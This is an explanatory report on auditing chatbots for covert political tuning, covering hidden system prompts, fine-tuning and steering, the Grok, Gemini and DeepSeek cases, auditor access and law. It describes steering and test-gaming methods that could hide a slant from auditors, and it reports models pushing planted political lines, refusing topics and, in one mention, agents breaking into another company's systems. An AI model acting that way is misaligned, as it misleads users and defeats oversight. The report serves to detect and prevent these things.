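# Auditing language models for covert political tuning with interpretability tools

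## What covert political tuning is and what an audit must show

Covert political tuning means deliberately training a language model, or steering it while it runs, to consistently favor a party, government, politician, ideology or policy position in its answers, without telling the people who use it. The term applies whichever side the model favors and whoever is responsible, who might be the developer, a new owner, an official with power over the company, or one employee with access to the right file. In an audit, someone else, usually a regulator or a researcher, tries to find out whether this happened and to support the answer with evidence.

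Some of that evidence sits inside the model, and following it takes a small amount of machinery.

### Weights, activations and directions

A language model takes in text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a score, called a logit, for every token that could come next. Software turns the scores into probabilities, picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The model's weights, usually billions of numbers, determine how the scores are computed. Developers set the weights by training, and they stay fixed once training ends. Pretraining on a very large body of text produces a base model, which continues whatever text it is given. Fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples, then turns the base model into an assistant that follows instructions. Part of this later training usually rewards the answers that human raters prefer, so any guidance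 the raters receive also shapes the weights.

Activations are the intermediate numbers that a model computes between the input and the logits, and they change with every text. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model whose weights Meta has published, has 4,096 of them for each token at each of its 32 layers. Each list of 4,096 numbers defines a point in a space with as many dimensions. Many concepts correspond to directions in that space, and the more a text has to do with a concept, the further its point lies along the concept's direction.

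In *The Neutral Mask*, Tam (2026) derives a direction of this kind for US party politics from 190,491 tweets by members of Congress. A simple classifier learned to tell Republican from Democratic tweets using only the activations at layer 18, and its coefficients define the direction, written ω̂. A text's partisan score is s = h · ω̂, where h is the text's list of activations. The score is calculated by multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the results. A positive score means that the model represents the text more like Republican tweets, and a negative score more like Democratic ones. Such a direction shows that the model can tell the parties apart, as one would expect of any model trained on so much political writing, but it doesn't show whether the model's answers favor one of them.

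### Where a political line can enter

Chatbot users interact with a served model, which is the whole system that answers them, including the weights. This system normally includes a system prompt, a set of instructions that the operator places before the user's message and that the user often can't see. It may also include a search tool, filters and software that adjusts the model as it runs. *The Invisible Editorial Layer* (Camargo, 2026) compares several of these components by whether they alter the weights. The table below extends that comparison to pretraining data and output filters.

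| Where the line enters | How it tilts the answers | Trace in the weights? |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining data | The choice of sources shapes what the model learns | Yes |
| Fine-tuning | Examples or ratings favour one side's answers | Yes |
| System prompt | Hidden instructions tell the model how to treat a topic | No, though the text may leak |
| Search and retrieval | The system feeds the model sources from one side | No, though citations may show it |
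| Activation steering | Software adds a direction to the activations at run time | No |
| Logit steering | Software raises the scores of favoured words | No |
| Output filters | Software blocks or replaces finished answers | No |

Logit steering is the least familiar of these. For each candidate token w, the operator replaces the logit z(w) with z(w) + λs(w), where s(w) measures how well the token suits the favoured framing and λ sets the strength. The model can still say anything, but an answer about regulation mentions consumer protection a little more often than compliance costs, or the reverse. Camargo says this is a demonstration of feasibility and that he has no evidence of any major provider doing it for political or commercial ends.

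The right-hand column matters most to an auditor. Even a perfect examination of the weights would miss a political slant that comes entirely from a chatbot's system prompt, and steering at run time is hard to identify from outside.

### Three documented cases

Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, has the longest public record. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) lists incidents beginning in February 2025, when Grok kept Musk's name out of answers about misinformation. In May, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. In a statement reproduced by Gizmodo, xAI said that someone had made an unauthorized modification to the bot's prompt at about 3:15 a.m. on May 14, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic. xAI attributed the change to an employee (Newsday,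 2025) and said it had bypassed the company's code review for prompts (Bloomberg Law, *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches*, 2025).

Some of the July 2025 changes to Grok were public. Over the holiday weekend, xAI updated Grok's published instructions, telling it not to shy away from politically incorrect claims and to assume that some media information is biased. Fortune (2025) described an answer from those days in which Grok called electing more Democrats "detrimental" and cited the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. Days later, Grok was producing antisemitic posts and praising Hitler. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reports that xAI blamed a software update on the night of July 7. The update had pulled in a set of old instructions, including a line about not being afraid to offend people who are politically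 correct, and these stayed live for 16 hours. If that account is right, the published prompt did not include all the instructions Grok was following during that time.

The New York Times later ran what amounts to a controlled test of Grok's system prompts. Its reporters put 41 political questions from NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, to Grok through the developer interface (API), with the prompts xAI had used on different dates. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers* reports that by July 11 the prompt updates had moved answers to the right on more than half of the questions, mostly those on government and the economy, while answers on abortion and discrimination still leaned left. A business version of Grok without these prompts answered much more neutrally, about like ChatGPT or Gemini. This is good evidence that the prompts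 caused at least the part of the tilt that disappeared without them.

There is some evidence of shaping in training too. Business Insider's *Inside Grok's war on woke*, drawing on internal documents and seven current and former xAI employees, reported that xAI told the workers who label Grok's data, in a training document, to look out for "woke ideology" and "cancel culture". Nobody has shown how much these instructions affected the finished model.

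Google's Gemini drew the opposite complaint. In February 2024 Google suspended the chatbot's ability to generate pictures of people after requests for Nazi-era German soldiers returned racially diverse ones. Critics, most of them on the right, saw a progressive bias built into the product. Prabhakar Raghavan, then senior vice-president in charge, wrote on the company's blog that Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people but failed to account for requests where a range made no sense. He added that the model had also become more cautious than Google intended. He didn't say whether "tuning" meant training, hidden rewriting of users' requests, or both, so the case can't be confidently assigned to a layer.

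Chinese models follow the state's political line, and much of this behaviour is in the weights. Rules in force since August 2023 require public generative AI services in China to uphold "core socialist values". When DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, users found that it refused questions about the 1989 Tiananmen killings or answered questions about Taiwan in the government's terms. DeepSeek's own app sometimes erased an answer halfway through, which suggests an output filter. But R1's weights were public, and people who ran the model on their own machines without a filter saw much of the same behaviour. Perplexity, a US search company, had to train the model further to remove it. The closest DeepSeek has come to a statement is a remark in its technical report that R1 did worse on a Chinese test of factual questions because it refused some of them after safety training, though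 DeepSeek did not specify which ones. Researchers have since found a feature tied to the Chinese Communist Party inside Qwen, Alibaba's model family.

xAI's explanations attribute its 2025 incidents mainly to the prompt, Google's case is unclear, and the Chinese models' political line comes at least partly from training. Whether the Chinese case is covert depends on whether a published regulation counts as disclosure when users see no notice in the product itself. Apart from that case, there appears to be no publicly confirmed instance, as of December 2026, of a developer covertly fine-tuning a deployed model toward a political line. This offers little reassurance, because although prompts leak and a few companies publish them, training data rarely becomes public and outsiders cannot examine the weights of most commercial models.

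### Five claims of increasing difficulty

An accusation of covert political tuning bundles together five claims, and each takes more evidence than the one before:

1. The suspect model (the one under audit) differs from a reference model.
2. The difference is political.
3. It changes the answers that users receive.
4. A particular step introduced it, such as one training run or one edit to a prompt.
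5. Somebody took that step deliberately and did not disclose it.

Chatbots rarely give the same answer twice, so an auditor who finds a difference must first check whether it exceeds this ordinary variation. In Princeton CITP's *After the election, ChatGPT will (sometimes) tell you* (2026), 167 people in five US states sent election questions through their own ChatGPT accounts, twice with the memory feature on and twice with it off. The repeats were used to measure how much the answers varied when the setting stayed the same. Turning memory on changed the answers by more than this run-to-run variation (0.16 standard deviations, p < .001). Whether the change leaned toward the user's own party was much less certain (0.08 standard deviations, p = .07), and the team calls all of these figures preliminary.

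In *Don't Change My View*, Kröger and Barkett (2025) propose monitoring a chatbot by comparing its answers on sensitive topics at different dates. They concede that their statistical test is sensitive enough to react to typing errors in a system prompt. An alarm may therefore mean that the operator has started favouring a party, or only that someone corrected a spelling mistake in the prompt.

A political tilt measured through a model's API may not reach people who use the consumer product. In the autumn of 2026 the research studio Convovo, led by Tapan Parikh of Cornell University, asked two models through their APIs whom to vote for in nearly 500 US races, and told them to name one candidate without hedging. UA.News' *Grok chose Republicans in 92% of responses, while GPT chose Democrats*, which relays TechCrunch's reporting, says Grok 4.7 named the Republican in 92% of its answers and OpenAI's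 GPT-6.1 Sol named the Democrat in 97%. The consumer versions of ChatGPT and Grok declined to answer the same question. OpenAI replied that the API does not reflect what people see in ChatGPT, while Parikh said, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Picks Republicans in 92% of US Election Races*, that simple prompts got past the refusals and produced largely the same recommendations. Both claims can be true. Princeton CITP found that when ordinary users asked ChatGPT after the election whom they should have voted for, given some priority of theirs, it named a better-matching candidate in 34 of 616 answers. An auditor who reports only the forced API answers has therefore measured a tilt that most users will seldom encounter.

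Identifying which step caused the tilt is harder still, and Camargo gives a short proof that it can't be done in general from outputs alone. Suppose the model by itself gives each next token w the probability P(w), while the public sees Q(w). Adding log(Q(w)/P(w)) to every logit turns P into Q exactly, provided that every token with nonzero probability under Q also has nonzero probability under P. A differently trained model could produce Q without any steering, so someone who sees only Q can't tell the two systems apart.

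An auditor can often do better by switching components off. At TechCrunch's request, Parikh reran 30 races with web search disabled. GPT still chose the Democrat in 24, chose the Republican in one and refused to choose in five. Grok made no choice in 27 and chose Democrats in the other three. Parikh thinks GPT's preference comes from the model's weights and Grok's largely from what it searched for and found. Grok's sources fit this explanation, since a Christian conservative voter guide appeared in 39% of its original answers. But 30 races is a small sample, and every request to Grok included about 1,240 tokens that the researchers could not read or remove.

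Without switches of that kind, an auditor has to guess why a model's behavior changed. The US government launched a chatbot on America.gov on September 29, 2026, and it at first contradicted President Trump's false claim to have won the 2020 election. Within about a day it had stopped commenting on past elections, though it still contradicted some of his other claims (The Straits Times, *US government’s new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump*, 2026). The cause is not publicly known. A new line in the prompt, a filter, or a different model could explain the change, and it may have come from a political order or a nervous contractor.

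Evidence of intent and concealment comes mostly from documents and testimony, and even with that evidence, some changes to Grok are hard to classify. Whoever made the May 2025 change did so deliberately and without disclosing it, but xAI disowned it. Kröger and Barkett note that the altered prompt never became public. The "politically incorrect" instruction of July was company policy, and anyone could read it. Fox News has since quoted an xAI spokesperson calling Grok 4.20 "the only non-woke AI in existence", so at least the general political direction is hard to call a secret. A model can also have a political tilt that no one chose. xAI said in July 2025 that Grok 4, when asked for its opinion, would search for what xAI or Musk had said on the subject, and that it had changed the prompt to stop this; Willison (2025) links to the new wording. According to xAI, the behavior was a side effect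 of the model having information about who made it. Fine-tuning for an unrelated purpose can also shift a model's politics without anyone intending it.

### Choosing what to compare with

The first claim on the list refers to a reference model because there is no neutral model to compare with. The political centre varies by country, year and question. For example, an answer on health insurance midway between the two US parties would be well to the right in most of Europe. Giving both sides equal space doesn't make a model neutral either, because on some questions, such as who won the 2020 US presidential election, one side is wrong and equal space would favour it.

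Tests of political bias also have no agreed neutral baseline. Schaul (2026), in *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*, tested chatbots for the Washington Post in June and found that Grok cited left-leaning arguments more often than right-leaning ones, on average. Convovo's 92% result for Republicans came four months later. The model versions may have differed, but the tests differed too. Schaul looked at the arguments in answers to policy questions, while Convovo forced a choice between named candidates with web search on. Tam suspects that forced choices account for much of the left lean that earlier studies reported, since a model told to agree or disagree cannot give a balanced answer.

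Measurements inside the model have the same problem. Tam ran 84 prompts through the instruction-following version of Llama 3.1 8B and found partisan scores averaging 0.169, while tweets by Republican members of Congress average only 0.080 on the same scale. Those scores would put the model to the right of congressional Republicans, but its answers to all 84 prompts read as balanced, so zero on this scale does not mean neutral. Tam traces about two-thirds of the offset from zero to a constant in her analysis tool, which was trained on the congressional tweets, and most of the rest to a formal, itemised style that was more common in Republican tweets. She suggests that the constant reflects the average tweet, but that is hard to reconcile with her own figures, since Democratic tweets average −0.086 and the overall average should fall between the parties' averages.

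Comparing the audited model with a second model solves part of the problem. If an instrument's reading is a model's true position plus a fixed error b, subtracting one model's reading from the other's removes b. This works only if the error is the same for both models, which is a safer assumption the more they have in common. Auditors have four realistic options for the second model.

The previous release of the same model is usually the best reference for comparison. It shares most of its history with the suspect model, so a difference points to something the developer did in between. A copy from just before the disputed training is even better, because a new release bundles hundreds of changes and only a few of them may affect politics. However, a political slant already present in the older version will not show up in the comparison, and the developer has to keep the old copy and hand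 it over. If the suspected cause is a prompt or a memory feature, the natural reference is the current model with that component removed, which is the comparison the New York Times and the Princeton team used.

Comparing a model with its base model captures every change made after pretraining, including a political line carried through several releases. It also captures all the ordinary work of making an assistant. In Tam's comparison, the base model's scores ranged from −0.5 to 1.253 and the finished model's from −0.011 to 0.388, though nobody had set out to make Llama partisan. (Tam also warns that the direction came from the finished model, so the base model's scores can't be read as partisan positions.) A base model isn't impartial either. When this one was given the start of a sentence about Medicare for All, its continuation called the policy a disaster for the American people. Its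 continuation of a sentence about Trump's presidency called the presidency a disaster for the environment. Anything partisan in the pretraining data is in both models, so it cancels out in the comparison.

A rival's model is a poor baseline, although anyone can query it today without permission. Grok and GPT picked the same candidate in fewer than 10% of Convovo's races, which shows that at least one of them leans politically but not which one. The two companies also differ in data, training methods, search tools and safety rules, so a gap between their products is very weak evidence of what either company did on purpose.

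Averaging over a panel of models reduces the effect of any one model's quirks and makes an outlier easy to spot. But any political lean the panel's models share becomes part of the baseline. Schaul cites several academic studies that found chatbots tending to favour left-leaning positions. If they are right, a model tuned to match the average voter would appear to lean right compared with such a panel, and a model tuned slightly to the left might not stand out. The baseline also shifts as developers update the panel's models, so an auditor has to record the exact versions and dates.

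The best reference for testing a charge of covert tuning is therefore the copy of the model from just before the disputed step, and it is worth pushing for. If an auditor can't get it, the previous release is the fallback. A panel can help an auditor decide which models deserve this effort, but it can't show that a developer changed anything.

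## The access an auditor needs and who can obtain it

Only the developer holds the copy of the model from just before the disputed training, and hardly anyone can compel a developer to hand it over. Most auditors can only chat with the model. Several other kinds of access are easier to obtain than the earlier copy and reveal much more than chat does.

### Six levels of access

An auditor with chat access types questions and reads the answers, as any user does. That is enough to test a product's politics, and repeated tests can show a change between dates or versions.

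The next level adds token probabilities, or the logits behind them. If an auditor asks for a one-word choice between two candidates, one version of the model might pick the first candidate 50% of the time and the next version 52% of the time. With chat alone, the auditor would have to ask each version about 9,800 times for an 80% chance of detecting that shift at the usual 5% significance level. With token probabilities, one query to each version gives both figures. The advantage shrinks with longer answers, because a model can word the same political point in many ways. Some developers' interfaces return probabilities for only a few top tokens, or for none.

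The third level of access is to the model's activations, which let an auditor score answers along a political direction like Tam's and look for a political slant that careful wording hides. With full weights, the auditor can also intervene by pushing the activations along that direction to see whether the answers change, training the model further to bring out dormant behavior, or searching systematically for prompts that trigger a hidden political position. Without such interventions, an auditor can show that a pattern inside the model accompanies certain answers but not that it causes them.

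The last two levels concern the model's history. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights that the developer saved during training. By comparing an earlier checkpoint with a later one, an auditor can isolate what the training between them changed. Run records log which examples went into each training run, with what settings and on whose instruction. An auditor can use them with the training data to identify the disputed step and the people behind it.

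The numbers in the table refer to the five claims in an accusation of covert tuning: (1) there is a difference, (2) it is political, (3) it reaches users, (4) it came from a particular step, and (5) it was deliberate and undisclosed.

| Access | Methods it adds | Claims it can support |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | Test questions, repeated across dates and versions | 1 to 3, if the questions bring out the line |
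| Token probabilities or logits | The same comparisons with far fewer queries | 1 and 2, for smaller shifts |
| Activations | Probes; feature analysis with an existing dictionary | 2, by showing which concepts are active |
| Full weights | Activation steering, further training, new sparse autoencoders, searches for triggers | 2 and 3, by showing that something internal changes the answers |
| Earlier checkpoint | Model diffing, including crosscoders | 1, and 4 as far as the training between the two copies |
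| Training data and run records | Reading the examples, the raters' guidance and the change logs | 4 and 5 |

Claim 3 also requires a check of the served product, including its system prompt and filters. An auditor doesn't need to obtain the levels of access in order. Chat access to the earlier checkpoint may be more useful than the full weights of the finished model with nothing to compare them to. A leaked training document can support claim 5 without any access to the model.

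The usual labels for these levels of access are imprecise. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) classes limited access to probabilities and activations as "grey-box", between black-box and white-box. In an audit report, "grey-box access" alone could mean access to probabilities, activations or both, so the report should list what the auditor had.

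### The case for going beyond chat

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) makes the standard argument for deeper access, based on a review of existing techniques rather than a new experiment. It argues that auditors can try only a tiny share of the possible inputs, so they will probably miss a behavior that needs an unusual trigger. Chat access also prevents them from testing the model and its filters separately. Finally, a developer who knows the test questions can fix the answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw. This last problem is acute for political audits because many of the standard questionnaires are public.

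One of their examples is an auditor who wants to know whether a model panders to users who reveal that they are conservative or liberal. Test conversations can reveal pandering, but finding none proves little. If a classifier applied to the model's activations can't distinguish conservative users from liberal ones, the auditor has much stronger evidence that the model won't treat them differently. This result is probably rare, since large models pick up political cues easily. A classifier can also fail because the auditor built it badly.

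Casper and colleagues also describe outside-the-box access, which covers documents, code, training data and the developer's own test results. It includes old and new versions of the weights, which auditors can use to judge whether a developer's attempt to fix a flaw worked. An auditor of political tuning would compare the two versions to find out what the developer added.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) puts more emphasis on limited access and treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit. Black-box access works on every kind of model, carries fewer risks than deeper access, and captures how the system behaves in practice. Cen and Alur leave open when an auditor needs more, so the two papers disagree less than their difference in emphasis suggests.

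In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) tried to measure these needs by training small neural networks to act as auditors. They varied each auditor's size, the number of queries it could make and how much of the audited model it could see. One task was to estimate the gap between a classifier's average predictions for two groups of people. Deeper access cut the error by only 0.01 to 0.03, while more queries cut it by 0.04 to 0.10 when the auditing network was reasonably large. Another task was to catch a developer who reports the model's response to a different input from the one the auditor submitted. Auditors that saw only final predictions did no better than chance, whatever their other resources, but performance improved as auditors saw more of the model's internals.

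The third task was to detect lies by four open-weight language models of 24 to 72 billion parameters. The score is AUROC, the chance that the detector rates a random lie as more suspicious than a random honest reply, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Without activations, a detector trained on 3,000 transcripts reached 0.90 on average. With the activations of a single layer, it reached 0.92 with 100 transcripts and 0.98 with 3,000. Deeper layers added almost nothing for most models. But detectors with full access fell from 0.99 to 0.67 on kinds of lies absent from the training transcripts, and for one kind, more access made the results worse.

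Goyal and colleagues didn't test for political lines, so applying their results here takes some guesswork. Measuring how far a model's answers tilt resembles the fairness task, because the answers already contain the information, and more questions should help more than deeper access. Working out whether something inside the model produces the tilt looks more like lie detection. Detection got worse on unfamiliar lies, which should worry anyone planning to use a ready-made detector, because it will have learned from political lines that researchers planted, and a real one may look different.

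### Developers' objections

Developers worry first about trade secrets, because their training data and methods are valuable to rivals. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, citing two people familiar with the talks, reports that Anthropic and OpenAI feared evaluators working inside the companies could take proprietary information to competitors. Stolen weights would be worse, because a thief would have the whole product and could train away its safeguards. Privacy is also a concern, since training data and chat logs can contain personal information.

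While lobbying on the EU's AI Act in 2021, Google claimed that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system than direct access to its source code, such as checking inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated. Google may be right about source code when auditors are looking for political tuning, because the code mostly describes a generic system. But tuning introduced through training would be in the weights, and Google's claim doesn't justify denying auditors access to those.

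Casper and colleagues propose several ways to give auditors access without handing over the model. An auditor could work on site in a secure room, as inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency do at nuclear facilities. Confidentiality agreements and conflict-of-interest rules could follow those of financial auditing. The developer could also keep the weights on its own servers and run the auditor's analyses through a research interface. In one version, the auditor develops tests on a mock model and mock data, then submits them to be run on the real ones, which would also limit exposure of personal information.

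An auditor may be able to reconstruct a model's weights from an interface that returns only activations. Much of a layer's computation consists of multiplying a list of activations x by a matrix of weights W. Someone who can see both x and the result, y = Wx, can solve for W after collecting as many independent inputs as x has entries, which is 4,096 inputs for a list of 4,096 activations. Casper and colleagues warn about this kind of reconstruction and suggest a process in which developers can contest particular requests and have someone adjudicate.

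A simpler defence is to return less data. Goyal and colleagues' lie detectors used activations averaged over the whole reply and compressed to 256 numbers, so an auditor may not need the raw activations. They found most of the benefit in the layer closest to the output, but returning only that layer could cause an auditor to miss political tuning, since Tam read her partisan direction at layer 18 of 32.

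### Who can demand what

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues wrote in *Frontier AI Auditing* (January 2026) that outsiders' access still depended on the developer's discretion and was often limited to black-box queries. The EU has since gained the power to demand more access, but their description still mostly holds elsewhere.

| Route | Who may ask | For what | Weights or earlier checkpoints? |
|---|---|---|---|
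| EU AI Act, Articles 91 and 92 | The European Commission, with experts it appoints | Documents, then access to the model | Weights yes; checkpoints arguable |
| EU Digital Services Act, Article 40 | Vetted researchers, through a national regulator | Data from very large platforms and search engines | No mention of either |
| US memo M-26-04 | Federal agencies buying a model | Documents, prompts, filter rules, bias tests | Advises against demanding weights; no mention of checkpoints |
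| Illinois SB 315 | An auditor the developer hires | Material for a safety audit | Only if that audit needs them |
| California AB 1405 | Nobody | Registration of auditors | No |
| Pledges of September 2026 | Evaluators the developer chooses | Whatever the two sides agree | Possible, with no guarantee |

#### The European Union

Under Article 91 of the AI Act, the European Commission can require the provider of a general-purpose model to supply the model's technical documentation and any further information necessary for checking compliance. The documentation must cover training methods, key design choices and the origin of the data. Article 92 allows the Commission's AI Office to examine the model itself, either to check whether the provider has met its obligations when the information from Article 91 isn't enough, or to investigate systemic risks. Since August 2026, the Commission has been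 able to fine providers that refuse up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), the Commission can ask for model weights, source code, the hosting infrastructure and the ability to inspect and modify the system's state as it runs, with access equal to or greater than that of the provider's employees. It can also make the provider switch off logging of the examination, which would stop the provider from learning the test questions. The list of what the Commission can ask for doesn't mention earlier checkpoints, but it is open-ended, and if employees can load old copies, the Commission could reasonably ask to do the same. A provider could reply that Article 92 concerns only "the general-purpose AI model concerned", and the text doesn't make clear whether that includes earlier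 checkpoints.

It is less clear that a political line would justify using these powers. The Act has no general ban on political lines in models and no duty to disclose them, so the compliance ground applies only indirectly, for example if a provider left political fine-tuning out of its documentation. The systemic-risk ground looks more promising. The Act's definition of systemic risk includes negative effects on fundamental rights and on society as a whole, a recital mentions democratic processes, and the EU's code of practice for these models lists harmful manipulation among the risks that signatories must assess. But the definition also requires the risk to be specific to a model's high-impact capabilities, and a political line doesn't depend on such capabilities, since even a small model can have one.

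A strong political tilt in a chatbot with a hundred million users, shortly before an election, would plausibly meet this ground, but a mild tilt in a little-used one probably wouldn't. The AI Office can use this ground only for models classified as posing systemic risk. Most are classified this way because of the computing power used to train them, but the European Commission can also designate a model using criteria such as its number of users.

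The Act treats AI systems intended to influence elections or voting as high-risk, and national authorities will be able to obtain the training data of high-risk systems. But these rules don't apply until December 2027, and a developer covertly tuning a chatbot is unlikely to declare that purpose.

Researchers can't use the AI Act's powers themselves. They can take part only if the Commission appoints them as independent experts. Before appointing them, the Commission considers, among other things, their contracts with AI providers over at least the previous 12 months.

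The Digital Services Act gives researchers their own route to access, and its subject matter fits political tuning better. Vetted researchers can ask a national regulator to obtain data from a very large online platform or search engine, one with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, to study systemic risks. These explicitly include effects on elections and civic discourse. A study of Grok's replies on X would fit, but a standalone chatbot is covered only if the Commission designates the service. Article 40 doesn't mention weights or checkpoints, and a platform can ask the regulator to amend a request that would expose trade secrets or weaken its security. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access even to public data.

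#### The United States

The legal rule closest to covert political tuning is in US federal procurement. President Trump's July 2025 order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* set truth-seeking and ideological neutrality as the two principles for language models that agencies buy. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), the White House budget director's memo M-26-04, turned them into contract requirements. Developers must not intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments in a model's outputs unless the user prompts them or can readily see them. The test therefore includes both intent and concealment, the two elements of the fifth claim.

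The memo's means of checking are weaker. Agencies must request an acceptable use policy, summary documents (model, system or data cards), user guides and a channel for complaints. If they want more assurance, they may ask about system prompts, training steps that affect factual accuracy, filters, the vendor's own bias tests and any changes to comply with a foreign government's rules. Where practicable, they should avoid requiring vendors to disclose model weights. An agency can end the contract if a vendor refuses to correct a violation. Hickok (2026) objects that the memo lets vendors evaluate themselves and requires little scrutiny of existing contracts. The memo also covers only what agencies buy, which may differ from the public product, and it expires in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it.

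Agencies have begun to apply it, and the Department of Energy (2026) made it department-wide purchasing policy in May. The General Services Administration, which handles much federal buying, has proposed going further. A March 2026 draft of its contract clause would have let the government run automated assessments at any time using its own benchmarks, according to GovWin IQ's *GSA Delays Inclusion of AI Clause in Upcoming MAS Refresh*. That would at least have replaced the vendor's tests with the buyer's. Letson, Fuentes and Delmare (2026) describe a June revision that passes the duties down to developers with no direct government contract. The law firm Jenner & Block considers the revision's requirements on unbiased AI stricter than the March draft's. The revision was still a proposal when Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* appeared, with comments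 open until August 3.

Illinois's SB 315 requires large frontier developers to undergo an independent audit every year, beginning in 2028 at the earliest. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes this duty as unique to Illinois. According to the law firm Latham & Watkins, the auditor gets all materials reasonably necessary for the work. These might include the model's weights, but the audit only covers compliance with the Act, and LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) summarises the Act's subject as catastrophic risk, cybersecurity and internal governance. Covert political tuning falls outside the Act unless it becomes a safety problem. State officials may also not see the full findings. DLA Piper (2026) found no provision that explicitly entitles any state body to the unredacted report, though developers must keep it until five years after they stop deploying the model.

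The 2025 text of California's AB 1405 would have the state enrol AI auditors, set rules for their conduct and take complaints about them. That could help a regulator find a trustworthy auditor, but the bill gives auditors no right to enter a developer's premises or inspect a model.

#### The September pledges

Voluntary access could in principle go further than any of these laws. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to embed outside evaluators, and the company later named Accenture as its first partner in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Embedded evaluators would have access comparable to an employee's and could observe models during training. This would be close to ideal for a political audit, since they might see checkpoints, data and decisions as they happen. Anthropic added that no standards yet exist for what such evaluators should see or how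 they should report it. OpenAI has also promised to embed outside assessors.

On September 29, six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Each company works with an outside auditor or evaluator, but the accord sets no common testing method and names no government-appointed auditor (Business Standard, *US AI accord*). The accord's controls mainly concern cyber, biological and chemical threats, so a company could comply fully without letting anyone check its models for covert political tuning.

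The practical terms of access are not yet settled. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, had begun to receive employee-like access and would publish its risk assessments. Anthropic also gave training information as an example of what may be too commercially sensitive to publish, but an auditor needs that information to prove the fourth and fifth claims in public. Anthropic pays Accenture for its evaluation. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic says pooled or government funding would be better.

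In early October, according to Reuters, Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic says that evaluators it has worked with before decide what to publish, but that it reserves the right to approve reports from new ones. OpenAI says it redacts only confidential information. Employees who might help an evaluator also have reason to be careful. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI dismissed three people for mishandling sensitive information. Two of them believe they were actually dismissed for how they communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes.

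An earlier investigation shows how narrow invited access can be. After OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, three METR researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices. Goyal and colleagues note that the researchers worked through seven questions agreed in advance and couldn't query the main model involved, and that OpenAI could redact non-public information from their report.

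### Models anyone can download

An auditor of an open-weight model needs nobody's permission. Anyone can download versions of Llama, Qwen or DeepSeek's R1, read the activations, intervene in them and repeat another auditor's measurements. This is why so much research on political directions uses these models.

The training history of open-weight models is harder to get than the weights. Developers often publish both the base model and the finished assistant, but they seldom publish the checkpoints saved between the two, when political fine-tuning would normally take place, and rarely release all the fine-tuning data. An auditor therefore often has to use the base model as the reference. The Allen Institute for AI is an exception because it publishes checkpoints, data and code for its OLMo models. These models are useful for practicing an audit, but few people get political information from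 them. An auditor also has to confirm that a company's chatbot runs the weights the company published.

### Should governments audit political content?

A government that can inspect a model for political bias can also pressure its developer to change the answers. In the United States, this is partly a constitutional problem. *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) concerned Texas and Florida laws against what sponsors considered the suppression of conservative posts. The Supreme Court wrote that a state may not interfere with private speech to advance its own idea of ideological balance. Disclosure laws can also fail in court. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that required platforms to report how they handle categories such as hate speech and disinformation. Republican legislatures passed the Texas and Florida laws and a Democratic one passed California's,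 so the temptation to apply such pressure exists in both parties. Courts have not yet settled to what extent a chatbot's answers are protected speech.

Even lawful audits carry a real risk of partisan use. In July 2025 Andrew Bailey, then Missouri's Republican attorney general, demanded information from Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, complaining that chatbots had ranked Donald Trump last among recent presidents on antisemitism. The order behind the federal purchasing rules, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", names one side's complaint in its title. A later administration could use the same contract powers against whatever it regards as ideology.

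Defenders of audits can answer that disclosure is different from control. The law firm Akerman makes this point about Illinois's SB 315, which requires transparency and leaves the judgment to the public, and does not on its face let the state declare outputs good or bad. An audit for covert tuning can follow the same principle. If it found that a developer had politically tuned a model and hidden it, the remedy would be to tell users. A company that wants to sell a conservative or progressive chatbot could still do so openly.

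This is a good answer to the charge that audits dictate content. It is less convincing on compelled speech, given the California ruling, and it doesn't address selective enforcement, since an official can apply a neutral test only to the companies he dislikes. The best protection is probably to audit every chatbot above a set number of users on a fixed schedule, using published methods and the same mirrored questions about left and right, so that officials can't choose which companies to audit. Private researchers could avoid most of the constitutional problems by running the audits themselves, but US law gives them no general right to see the inside of a closed model.

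## Checking that the model examined is the model users get

An audit of a model's weights covers only the weights the auditor received, even if the auditor has legal powers to inspect them. If the company's chatbot runs another version, places a hidden paragraph about an election before each user's question, or steers the model's activations as it runs, users can get a political line that the audit could not have found. A mismatch can also make a balanced product look biased, for example when the system prompt corrects a political lean in the weights.

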